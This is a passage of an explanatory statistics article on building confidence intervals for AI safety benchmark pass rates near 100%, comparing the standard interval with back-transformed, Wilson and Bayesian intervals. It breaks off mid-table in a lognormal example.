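# Back-transformed confidence intervals for safety benchmark scores near the ceiling

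## What does a safety benchmark score estimate, and what is coverage?

A back-transformed confidence interval is a range of uncertainty calculated on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm, and then converted to the original scale. Statisticians use such intervals when an estimate lies close to a limit it cannot pass. A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts, typically requests for harmful help, and a rule for scoring a model's replies. Recent language models score near the top of many safety benchmarks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists 99.53% harmless responses on the company's claude.ai service, with an error bar of 0.08 percentage points either way. The usual method for calculating error bars becomes unreliable this close to the 100% ceiling.

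### Pass/fail scores and graded scores

A pass/fail score is 1 if the model's reply did not help with the requested harm and 0 if it did. The average of these scores is the pass rate, such as Anthropic's 99.53%, and the failure rate is one minus the pass rate.

A graded score allows for partial failures. A judge, often another language model, marks each reply against a rubric, and the evaluators put the marks on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of five safety benchmarks, four of which use this method. Two judge models mark each reply, and the score is the mean of their marks.

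Two invented data sets of twenty prompts each show what such scores look like near the ceiling:

- Pass/fail: nineteen scores of 1 and one score of 0.
- Graded: seventeen scores of 1, two of 0.875 and one of 0.25.

Both sets have a mean of 0.95 and a median of 1, but the behaviour differs. In the first set, one reply in twenty helped with the harm, while in the second, three replies scored below 1, two of them only slightly.

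Evaluators sometimes turn graded scores into pass/fail scores, and the pass rate then depends on the cut-off. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the HELM Safety data and counted only a perfect 1.0 from both judges as a pass. Under that rule, the graded set above has a pass rate of 0.85, compared with its mean of 0.95. Three of the real test sets still had mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 across the audited models, with almost every model passing almost every item. One of them is SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. Its creators labelled replies by hand as safe or unsafe, whereas the HELM Safety scores in AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a Stanford data page, keep the judges' intermediate marks. The page lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the better models from each other.

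### The sample and the target quantity

Users will type prompts that no benchmark contains, so a benchmark score is mostly of interest as evidence about those. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by supposing that the test questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Miller writes the score on question $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

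where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question over many possible replies and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of the one reply that the evaluators happened to get. The target quantity, the fixed unknown number that an interval is meant to contain, is then the mean $\mu$ of $x$ over the whole super-population. It could also be the median score over all prompts of that kind.

Some evaluators want a different number: the model's average on exactly these questions, with no claim about others. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and calls the population mean "generalized accuracy". It leaves the choice to the evaluator but recommends stating it, because the two need different error bars. The reason is visible in Miller's formula for the variance of the mean of $n$ scores,

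$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n} ,$$

in which $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the luck on question $i$. $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ comes from the draw of the questions. Anyone who cares only about the fixed benchmark should leave it out, since a repeat of the test would use the same questions.

The difference can be large. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run of that benchmark, but its score on a fresh set of problems would vary. Ye also cites a result by Zhou and colleagues on code tests with repeated runs, in which an interval that pooled all the runs was too wide by a factor of about two for the fixed problems and too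 narrow by about the same factor for new ones. Ye regards the fixed benchmark as the right target for comparing two models on the same problems or for reporting performance on a published benchmark itself, and the population as the right target when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. A claim that a model is safe to release is about such a wider class.

Treating the prompts as a random sample is most reasonable when someone drew them at random from a defined pool. For two cybersecurity tests, Anthropic sampled real traffic. One sample came from vulnerability-discovery requests that its monitoring probes had detected, and the other came from a general mix of cyber-related sessions with two earlier models. Even these samples can represent only the pools they came from, so the first cannot represent requests that the probes missed.

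Most benchmark authors write or collect their prompts by hand, so the population is hypothetical and consists of all the prompts the same authors might as easily have chosen. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of AI evaluators, advises that more diverse test items reduce the risk of shared quirks affecting the result and support broader inferences. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the reasoning applies to refusal tests too. SimpleSafetyTests contains only simple requests, by design, so a high score on it is evidence about blunt requests but little evidence about disguised ones.

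The draws also need to be independent. One of Anthropic's tests, on influence operations, generates ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios. If conversations from the same scenario tend to go well or badly together, the 160 conversations carry less information than 160 independent draws would. No interval described here corrects for a judge that marks replies wrongly or for selecting only prompts that an older model failed. Both problems bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not reduce that bias.

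### Standard error and the central limit theorem

Another twenty prompts from the same population would give a somewhat different mean. The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean over such repeats. An evaluator with only one sample estimates it from the spread of the scores:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2} .$$

For pass/fail scores with an observed pass rate $\hat p$, evaluators usually use $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which gives almost the same number. The pass/fail set above has a standard error of 0.049. The graded set has a smaller one, 0.038, because partial marks lie closer to the mean than zeros do. Miller points out that the Llama 3 technical report used the pass/fail formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

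The step from a standard error to an interval relies on the central limit theorem. In words: the mean of many independent scores from one distribution varies approximately like a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, whatever the shape of the distribution of single scores, provided that its variance is finite. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, state it as

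$$\sqrt{n}\,(\bar s-\mu)\;\xrightarrow{d}\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and the arrow means that the distribution on the left approaches the one on the right. The theorem is about a limit. It does not tell an evaluator whether twenty prompts are enough, or two thousand.

A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the standard interval, $\bar s \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, known as the Wald interval when applied to proportions. An error bar of one standard error either way captures the true value only about 68% of the time, as Arawjo (2026) warns in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. For the pass/fail set, the standard interval runs from 0.854 to 1.046, even though a pass rate cannot exceed 1.

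### Coverage, and what 95% refers to

Suppose a model's true pass rate over all prompts of some kind is 0.95, and an evaluator runs the same evaluation 1,000 times, each time with twenty new prompts from that population. Each run gives its own pass rate and its own interval. The share of the 1,000 intervals that contain 0.95 estimates the method's coverage. The coverage the method is supposed to have, usually 95%, is its nominal level. If a method's actual coverage is 95%, about 950 of the intervals should contain 0.95, give or take 14 by chance. For the standard interval in this example, the expected number is about 640.

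Coverage is therefore a property of a method under stated conditions. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) follows Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who founded the theory, in defining an X% confidence interval as one that comes from a procedure whose intervals have an X% probability of containing the true value in repeated sampling, whatever that value is. The paper uses a deliberately silly procedure to illustrate how little this implies about any single interval. The procedure takes two measurements of a continuous quantity and reports an interval containing every real number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It has exactly 50% coverage, but anyone who has seen the result knows for certain whether the interval contains the true value.

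An evaluator who computes a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.99 therefore cannot conclude that the true pass rate has a 95% probability of lying in it. That conclusion requires a Bayesian credible interval. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the pass rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all pass rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, nineteen passes in twenty give a Beta(20, 2) distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 0.762 to 0.988. Given that prior, the pass rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. A different prior would give a different range, and the difference can be noticeable with twenty prompts and a score near the ceiling.

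Credible intervals also have a coverage, which can be measured in a simulation by counting how often they contain the known true value. Bowyer and colleagues compare both types of interval this way. In their basic experiment, they drew the true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1, so their figures are averages over good and bad models. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, instead calculate coverage separately for each true rate $p$ and sample size $n$. For a model that passes 99.5% of prompts, coverage matters at or near that rate, and a good average over the whole range can hide poor coverage there. Brown and colleagues also note that the coverage of intervals from pass/fail data cannot always equal the nominal level exactly. With 20 prompts, there are only 21 possible totals and so only 21 possible intervals, and coverage jumps when the true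 rate crosses an endpoint of one of them.

### Skewness

The normal curve is symmetric, and scores near the ceiling are not. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. For a score $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3} .$$

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives the largest deviations the most weight. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and strongly negative when most scores are at the ceiling and a few are far below it. For pass/fail scores the formula reduces to $(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is −4.1 at a pass rate of 0.95 and −14.0 at 0.995. The invented graded set has a skewness of −3.8, almost all of which comes from the single mark of 0.25.

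Averaging $n$ independent scores reduces the skewness from $\gamma$ to $\gamma/\sqrt n$, so the mean of twenty pass/fail scores at a true rate of 0.95 still has a skewness of about −0.9. Halving that skewness takes four times as many prompts.

### Transforming an estimate and converting it back

A transform replaces the score scale with another on which the limit at 1 disappears. The logit is a common choice for proportions:

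$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

A pass rate of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, so its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, is 2.944. The inverse function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns 2.944 back into 0.95. A pass rate of one half has a logit of 0, and the logit grows without limit as the rate approaches 1, so an interval on the logit scale can extend on both sides of the estimate without reaching a boundary.

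Suppose the interval on the logit scale extends 2 units in each direction, from 0.944 to 4.944, which is roughly what twenty prompts give. The inverse function converts these ends to 0.720 and 0.993, the ends of the back-transformed interval. They must lie between 0 and 1 because $e^{-x}$ is positive for every finite $x$, so the inverse always divides 1 by a number larger than 1.

The interval extends 0.230 below the estimate and 0.043 above it. Moving two units on the logit scale multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4. Dividing odds of 19 to 1 by 7.4 gives about 2.6 to 1, which is a far lower pass rate. Multiplying them gives about 140 to 1, but the pass rate rises only a little because it was already close to 1.

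Converting the ends of the interval back to the pass-rate scale does not change its coverage. The logit always increases with $p$, so the interval on the logit scale contains the logit of the true pass rate exactly when the converted interval contains the true pass rate. Any gain over the standard interval has to come from a better normal approximation on the logit scale. The argument also depends on averaging the scores first and then transforming the estimated mean, here 0.95. Transforming the twenty scores individually would give an infinite logit for every score of 1. Even with a transform that stays finite, transforming the scores before averaging and then converting back generally gives a different number from averaging first.

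## Why does the standard interval fail near the ceiling?

If a model passes all 100 prompts of a safety test, the estimated pass rate is 1, the estimated standard error $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ is 0, and the standard interval runs from 100% to 100%. But passing 100 prompts does not prove that the model never fails. Graded scores have the same problem when every reply gets the top mark. A 99% interval does not help, since 2.58 times 0 is still 0. Brown and colleagues calculated that with 20 items, the 99% interval contains the true rate only 88.3% of the time, averaged over all true rates, and that its coverage does not reach 99% at any of them.

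With a few failures, the interval has some width but extends above 100%. According to Bowyer and colleagues, this happens whenever the observed failure rate is above zero but below $1/(1+n/1.96^2)$. For 100 prompts that limit is 3.7%, so one, two or three failures put the upper end above 100%. On larger tests, three is still the most failures that can cause this, because the limit approaches $3.84/n$. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in language models' scores on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

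An evaluator can cut the interval off at 100% without reducing its coverage, because the true rate cannot be higher. But this does not change the lower end, which is usually the end that is wrong near the ceiling.

### Coverage at pass rates of 0.99 and 0.97

For pass/fail scores, anyone can calculate the coverage exactly: list every possible number of failures, check whether the resulting interval contains the true rate, and add up the binomial probabilities of those that do. For 100 independent prompts and a true pass rate of 0.99, the calculation looks like this:

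| Failures | Probability | Standard interval | Contains 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 1.000 to 1.000 | No, too high |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0.970 to 1.010 | Yes |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.953 to 1.007 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.937 to 1.003 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.922 to 0.998 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.907 to 0.993 | Yes |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | upper end at most 0.987 | No, too low |

When a model's true safe-response rate is 99% and a benchmark tests it on 100 independent prompts, the standard 95% interval contains the true rate only 63.3% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from perfect samples, which occur with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6%. A perfect score makes the estimated standard error zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and excludes the true rate. The interval falls entirely below the true rate in about one in 1,900 tests. In 98% of tests, the interval either has no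 width or extends past 100%.

At a true pass rate of 0.97, perfect samples are much rarer (4.8%), but coverage is still only 80.2%. Samples with one failure occur 14.7% of the time, and their interval, 0.9705 to 1.0095, starts just above 0.97. In total, 19.5% of intervals lie entirely above the true rate and 0.3% lie entirely below it.

Coverage drops sharply when the true pass rate is above 0.99. A model with a true pass rate of 0.999 passes all 100 prompts 90.5% of the time, so the standard interval contains the true rate in fewer than 10% of tests. Brown and colleagues point out that for any fixed number of items, coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0 or 1.

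### Why the misses flatter the model

Samples with no failures account for only about a quarter of the misses when the true rate is 0.97. Most of the others come from samples with one failure. Their estimate, 0.99, is two percentage points too high, and their standard error is 0.010 when the true value is 0.017. With the true standard error, the interval would have extended down to 0.957 and included 0.97. A sample with five failures gives an estimate two points too low, but its standard error is 0.022, so its interval still includes the true rate. The interval is therefore shorter when the sample overestimates the true rate than when it underestimates it.

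Graded scores behave the same way. The invented graded set of twenty marks has a mean of 0.95 and a standard error of 0.038, which gives an interval 15 points wide. If the draw had included another perfect reply instead of the one marked 0.25, the mean would have been 0.9875 and the standard error 0.0086. The interval would then be 3 points wide and start at 0.971, well above the original mean of 0.95.

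*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes the general pattern for data with a long right tail, the mirror image of scores near the ceiling. When the population is skewed, the sample mean and sample standard deviation are correlated, and the correlation does not weaken as the sample grows. A long tail in the data is a reason to worry that the sample contains too few replies from that tail, so a good interval has to extend further towards it. Hesterberg warns that intuition gets this wrong. When a test turns up one terrible reply, people may treat it as a fluke and suspect that the true mean is higher.

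### The Edgeworth correction

The studentised mean is the error of the sample mean divided by the estimated standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar s-\mu}{\mathrm{SE}} .$$

The standard interval contains $\mu$ exactly when $t$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If $t$ is above 1.96, the whole interval lies above $\mu$ and overstates the model's score.

An Edgeworth expansion starts from the normal curve and adds corrections in powers of $1/\sqrt n$. Hesterberg gives the first one for $t$:

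$$P(t\le x)=\Phi(x)+\frac{\gamma}{6\sqrt n}\,(2x^2+1)\,\varphi(x)+O(1/n).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$, $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the normal curve at $x$, and $\gamma$ is the skewness of a single score. The last term stands for errors that shrink at least as fast as $1/n$.

If the evaluator somehow knew the true standard error, the correction would be different:

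$$-\frac{\gamma}{6\sqrt n}\,(x^2-1)\,\varphi(x).$$

If the standard error is known rather than estimated, the skewness term has the opposite sign and, at $x=1.96$, is about a third of the size. The sample mean is itself skewed. With a true pass rate of 0.99, it can be at most one percentage point too high but several points too low. That skewness alone would make intervals that are too low the more common error. Estimating the standard error from the same sample outweighs this effect, so intervals that miss the true pass rate near the ceiling usually overstate it.

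At $x=1.96$ the factor $(2x^2+1)\varphi(x)/6$ equals 0.0846. Since $\gamma$ is negative near the ceiling, the chances of the two kinds of miss are approximately

$$P(\text{too high})\approx 0.025+0.0846\,\frac{|\gamma|}{\sqrt n},\qquad P(\text{too low})\approx 0.025-0.0846\,\frac{|\gamma|}{\sqrt n}.$$

Each one-sided error shrinks like skewness over the square root of $n$. When the two probabilities are added, the corrections cancel, because $(2x^2+1)\varphi(x)$ has the same value at 1.96 and −1.96. The error in the total has to come from later terms. Hoglund (1991), in *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation*, works these out for continuous data, and the total probability of a miss comes to about

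$$0.05+\frac{0.277+0.247\,\gamma^2-0.016\,\kappa}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are (0 for a normal distribution). This error shrinks like $1/n$, so doubling the number of items halves it.

The gap between the two rates is large in practice. The exponential distribution, for example, has a skewness of 2 and is often used to model waiting times. By Hoglund's formulas, it takes 118 observations from this distribution to bring overall coverage within one percentage point of 95%, but 1,144 to bring the miss rate on each side within half a point of 2.5%. Hesterberg uses a stricter standard, a miss rate between 2.25% and 2.75% on each side, and gets about 5,000.

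Hesterberg argues that misses on each side of the interval matter separately because nearly every practical finding is about a direction, so too few misses on one side do not offset too many on the other. This is hard to dispute for a safety test, since the person deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know how bad it might be, which depends on the lower end of the interval.

In Hesterberg's real-data example of 1,664 telephone repair times, a nominal 95% interval fell entirely below the true value 3.5% of the time, 39% more often than the intended 2.5%. Reducing that excess to 10% would require about 16 times as many repair times.

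The expansion is useful only when the correction is small. At a pass rate of 0.99 with 100 prompts, it gives an impossible probability of −5.8% that the interval is too low. The exact calculation is needed in such cases.

### Cochran's rule

William Cochran's 1977 textbook on survey sampling has a rule of thumb for when the standard 95% interval is acceptable:

$$n>25\,\gamma^2 .$$

Cochran's rule has a theoretical basis, although Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, call it crude. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derived it from an Edgeworth expansion and extended it to intervals with an estimated standard error. The extended version, $n>28+25\gamma^2$, is meant to give coverage of at least 94% (Qing and Valliant, *Extending Cochran's Sample Size Rule to Stratified Simple Random Sampling*). Setting the extra probability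 of a miss to 0.01 in Hoglund's formula, ignoring the kurtosis, and solving for $n$ gives these numbers.

For pass/fail scores at a true rate of 0.99, the squared skewness is 97, so Cochran's original rule requires about 2,400 prompts. It requires about 760 at 0.97 and about 4,900 at 0.995. All three sample sizes give between 23 and 25 expected failures, which is easier to remember near the ceiling. Qing and Valliant give a tax auditing example with almost the same skewness as a 0.99 pass rate (9.25 against 9.85 in absolute value). A simple random sample would need 2,169 of a company's 3,826 employees. They cut this to 38 by dividing the employees into bands by dollar amount and sampling each band separately. An evaluator could do the same only by knowing in advance roughly which prompts the model fails.

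With 2,426 prompts and a true pass rate of 0.99, an exact calculation shows that the standard interval covers the true rate 93.5% of the time, close to the rule's promised 94%. But the interval lies entirely above the true rate in 5.0% of tests and entirely below it in 1.5%. Some imbalance is built into the rule. Any test that only just satisfies it has $|\gamma|/\sqrt n=1/5$, for which the first Edgeworth correction predicts error rates of 4.2% and 0.8%. Keeping each error rate within half a percentage point of 2.5% requires $n>286\gamma^2$, or about 27,700 prompts at a pass rate of 0.99. Hoglund reaches the same figure of 286, as do Qing and Valliant.

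The bound is also hard to apply in practice because the true skewness is unknown. Hoglund suggests starting with a reasonably large sample, estimating the skewness from it, and adding observations until the sample satisfies the bound. But if every score in the sample is perfect, the skewness can't be estimated because the spread is zero, which leaves the sample skewness undefined.

### Why coverage jumps as the test grows

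Adding prompts does not steadily improve coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of the 95% interval for a true rate of 0.005, and by symmetry their results also apply to a pass rate of 0.995. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 prompts, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

Samples with exactly one failure cause the drop. Their interval for the failure rate extends up to about $2.958/n$, which falls from just above the true rate of 0.005 at 591 items to just below it at 592. The extra prompt therefore makes every one-failure sample miss, and coverage drops by the probability of those samples, 15.3%. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and falls to 85.2% at 954, where samples with two failures start to miss. It drops again at 1,279 items (to 87.5%), 1,583 items (to 88.9%) and 1,876 items (to 89.8%). Even at the favorable size of 591, 5.5% of samples miss, and samples with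 no failures account for 5.2 of those 5.5 percentage points.

Coverage also jumps when the test stays the same and the model changes slightly. With 100 items, Brown and colleagues found that coverage fell from 95.2% at a rate of 0.106 to 91.1% at 0.107.

Brown and colleagues attribute the errors to discreteness (the total is always a whole number) and skewness. Discreteness is the larger source of error for two-sided intervals, but skewness can matter more for one-sided error. The $1/n$ rate holds for continuous scores. For pass/fail scores, Hoglund shows that discreteness can shift the two-sided coverage by up to about $0.058/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. Keeping this shift within one percentage point at a pass rate of 0.99 takes about 3,400 prompts, 1,000 more than Cochran's rule requires.

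Statistics textbooks usually warn against the standard interval near 0 and 1 and give a condition for using it. Brown and colleagues collected the conditions from eleven popular texts and found all of them wanting:

- *The expected numbers of passes and failures, $np$ and $n(1-p)$, are both at least 5 (or 10), or $np(1-p)$ is.* Nobody can check this without knowing $p$, and it is not enough anyway. With 40 items and a true rate of 0.5, $np$ is 20 and $np(1-p)$ is 10, but the coverage is 91.9%.
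- *The same numbers, calculated from the observed rate, are large enough, or the estimate plus or minus three standard errors stays clear of 0 and 1.* An evaluator can check this. But coverage is a property of the method over all samples, so Brown and colleagues regard a condition that depends on the one sample at hand as meaningless.
- *The sample is "quite large", or at least 50 unless $p$ is very small.* They call the first version useless and the second misleading.

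They also proved that adding items to a test does not make a minimum expected count sufficient. If the only requirement is at least 5 expected failures and 5 expected passes, the worst-case coverage remains at or below 87.5% in the limit of infinitely many items. With a minimum of 10, the bound is 92.6%. When $n$ grows while the expected number of failures stays at 5, the number of failures approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 5, so it remains discrete and skewed however many prompts the test has. For example, the test with 1,279 items and a pass rate of 0.995 has 6.4 expected failures, which satisfies the "at least 5" condition, but the interval's coverage is 87.5%.

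### A simulation for language model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard interval under conditions meant to resemble language model evaluations. In the simplest experiment, a single model answers independent pass/fail questions. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They built intervals at 100 nominal confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The standard errors of the resulting coverage figures were around 0.001 or less.

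With 100 questions, the 95% standard interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The interval multiplies the standard error by 1.96, but a multiplier of 1.78 would be expected to give that coverage. The shortfall was larger with fewer questions. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to 95% coverage at all four sample sizes.

The bootstrap also did poorly. This method draws new samples of the same size from the observed scores, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their means as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per data set, and coverage still fell well below the nominal level in small tests. More resamples cannot help when all the observed scores are 1, because every resample then contains only ones and the interval again has zero width.

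The 92.5% average understates the problem near the ceiling because the true rates were spread evenly, with only about one in 100 above 0.99. A model with a true pass rate of 0.99 has a 36.6% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions, compared with 1 in 101 when the true rates are spread evenly.

In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment for high-scoring models, drawing the true rates from a Beta(100, 20) distribution, which has a mean of 0.83 and rarely goes above 0.90. The Bayesian interval, which still assumed a uniform prior, was now wider than necessary, though the excess disappeared fairly quickly with more data. Its coverage was generally at least as high as the standard interval's and often closer to the nominal level, especially in small tests.

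They also fixed the true rate at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, simulated 3,000 data sets for each, and reported much the same behaviour. At a true rate of 0.95, the standard interval's exact coverage is 14% with 3 questions, 40% with 10, 78% with 30 and 88% with 100. Many safety benchmarks now have scores well above 0.95, the highest fixed rate in the experiment.

### Are large test sets safe?

There is evidence that the standard interval is good enough for a large benchmark. *CleanScore* (2026), which introduces a method for auditing benchmarks, includes an exact calculation for samples from a "sparse" population of 1,000 items. The standard interval covered the true value 91.3% of the time with 50 items, 94.7% with 200 and 95.0% with 500. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the interval works when its assumptions hold, and they consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items. But they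 object to relying on it because nobody can easily tell in advance how many items are enough, and the better methods are as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. They deliberately avoid naming a sample size above which the standard interval is always safe.

Near the ceiling, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the standard interval is reliable than the number of prompts. *CleanScore* treats the standard interval as only descriptive if the audit has fewer than 200 items, or if fewer than 30 of the sampled items show a nonzero gap on the quantity it measures. If the same threshold of 30 were applied to failures on a safety test, the test would need about 3,000 prompts at a pass rate of 0.99 and 6,000 at 0.995.

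## Does a back-transformed interval cover the mean?

The answer depends on when the evaluator applies the transform. Two different procedures produce what people call a back-transformed interval:

- *Average-first*: average the scores, transform the average, build the interval on the new scale and convert its ends back.
- *Transform-first*: transform every score, average the transformed scores, build the interval around that average and convert its ends back.

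If a report mentions only "a 95% interval calculated on the log scale", the interval could be either average-first or transform-first. The average-first interval is for the mean, but the transform-first interval is usually for a different quantity, and near the ceiling it tends to make the model look safer than it is.

### Averaging first: the delta method

An evaluator who averages first has a standard error on the score scale but needs one on the transformed scale. The delta method supplies it by treating the transform $g$ as a straight line over the short distance between the sample mean $\bar s$ and the true mean $\mu$:

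$$g(\bar s)\approx g(\mu)+g'(\mu)\,(\bar s-\mu).$$

Only $\bar s$ varies from sample to sample, so the standard error of $g(\bar s)$ is the old standard error times the slope $g'$. Since $\mu$ is unknown, the evaluator uses the slope at $\bar s$. With an increasing transform, the interval is

$$g^{-1}\big(g(\bar s)\pm 1.96\; g'(\bar s)\,\mathrm{SE}\big).$$

The slope of the logit is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 21.05 at a pass rate of 0.95. For nineteen passes in twenty, multiplying the standard error of 0.0487 by this slope gives 1.03 on the logit scale. The 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 times that, or about two units, on each side of the estimate, as used earlier.

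For graded scores, an evaluator can take the log of the mean shortfall $\bar d$. The slope of the log is $1/\bar d$, so the interval for the mean shortfall runs from $\bar d\,e^{-1.96\,\mathrm{SE}/\bar d}$ to $\bar d\,e^{+1.96\,\mathrm{SE}/\bar d}$. The invented graded set of twenty marks has a mean shortfall of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.038. Its interval is 0.011 to 0.220 for the mean shortfall, or 0.780 to 0.989 for the mean score. The standard interval for the mean score was 0.876 to 1.024. Using the log lowers both ends of that interval, extending it towards the long tail of low scores, as Hesterberg recommends for skewed data.

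*Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (Samyak, Bates and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to the prediction error of random forests, which average many decision trees. The untransformed intervals fell entirely below the true error more often than entirely above it. The log transformation made the two kinds of miss closer in frequency.

The target is still the mean because the straight-line approximation improves as $\bar s$ approaches $\mu$. Together with the central limit theorem, this gives

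$$\sqrt n\,\big(g(\bar s)-g(\mu)\big)\;\xrightarrow{d}\;\mathcal N\big(0,\;g'(\mu)^2\sigma^2\big),$$

provided that the slope at $\mu$ is finite and not zero. The interval on the transformed scale therefore contains $g(\mu)$ with a probability that approaches 95%, and converting its ends back does not change that coverage.

The curve of $g$ does leave a small bias. Hirose, Ghosh and Oka (2025), in *Bias Corrected Variance Stabilizing Transformation for Small Area Estimation*, work it out for survey averages. For a plain mean of $n$ scores, their expansion becomes

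$$\mathbb E[g(\bar s)]= g(\mu)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\,g''(\mu)+\dots$$

The bias shrinks like $1/n$ but the standard error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias becomes negligible in a large test.

The delta method also works for other estimates, and the interval then covers the quantity being estimated. For example, *Robust inference for cyclic-stress accelerated life tests under interval monitoring* (2026) applies the log formula to an estimated median lifetime and to an estimated mean time to failure, which gives one interval for the median and another for the mean.

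In a small sample, the choice of transform still affects the endpoints of the interval. Using a square root instead of a log gives the graded set an interval from 0.848 to 0.997. In an example from Hesterberg, the choice changes the conclusion about a relative risk, the ratio of the risks in two groups. The 95% interval built on the original scale is 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The interval built on the log scale converts back to 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1. Hesterberg warns that analysts can pick the transform that gives the answer they want, which is a good reason to choose it before seeing the scores.

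### Transforming first: Jensen's inequality

The average of the transformed scores estimates $\mathbb E[g(X)]$, where $X$ is a single score or shortfall. Converting the transform-first interval back therefore gives an interval for $g^{-1}(\mathbb E[g(X)])$, however many prompts the test has.

Jensen's inequality says on which side of the mean this target lies. If $g$ bends downwards, as the log does, then

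$$\mathbb E[g(X)]\le g(\mathbb E[X]),$$

and for the log the two sides are equal only if $X$ never varies. Take two shortfalls, 0.01 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.13, but averaging their logs and converting back gives 0.05. The reported score would be 0.95 instead of 0.87.

With a log transform of the shortfall, the back-transformed interval is for the geometric mean shortfall, which for $n$ shortfalls is the $n$-th root of their product. The log and the square root of the shortfall both bend downwards, so both understate the mean shortfall. The logit and the arcsine transform, $\arcsin\sqrt p$, apply to the scores themselves and bend upwards above one half, so they overstate the mean score if all the scores are in that range.

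In one common case, when the transformed scores are symmetric, a back-transformed interval targets the median of the original scores. The mean of the transformed scores then equals their median, and because an increasing function keeps scores in order, converting that median back gives the original median. Lognormal data meet this condition exactly, since their logs are normally distributed. For other skewed data, Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) warn in *Analyzing lognormal data* that the geometric mean can be a poor estimate of the median.

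*Back-transformations in random-effects meta-analysis* (Igelmann, Pauly and Viechtbauer, 2026) reports that many researchers who pool the results of studies in a meta-analysis describe a back-transformed value as the mean effect when it is the median. If the true effects have a standard deviation of $\tau$ between studies on the log scale, the mean is $e^{\tau^2/2}$ times the median, so the two are equal when the true effects do not differ. In the paper's reanalysis of studies of ultrasound for detecting blood clots, $\tau$ was 1.76, and the estimated odds ratio was 0.11 as a median but 0.53 as a mean.

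### An example with lognormal shortfalls

Suppose a model's shortfalls are lognormal with a median of 0.02, and their logs have a standard deviation of 1.2. The mean shortfall is then

$$0.02\times e^{1.2^2/2}=0.02\times 2.054=0.041,$$

so the true mean score is 0.959. A lognormal variable can exceed 1 and a shortfall cannot, but here that happens in only about one draw in 1,800. Capping the shortfalls at 1 would lower the mean from 0.0411 to 0.0408.

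An evaluator grades 200 replies, and the sample happens to match the population in its averages and spreads. The standard error of the mean log is $1.2/\sqrt{200}=0.085$, so the transform-first interval is $\ln 0.02\pm 0.166$, which converts back to 0.017 to 0.024. The other two methods give very different results:

| Method | Interval for the shortfall | Interval for the score |
|---|---|---|
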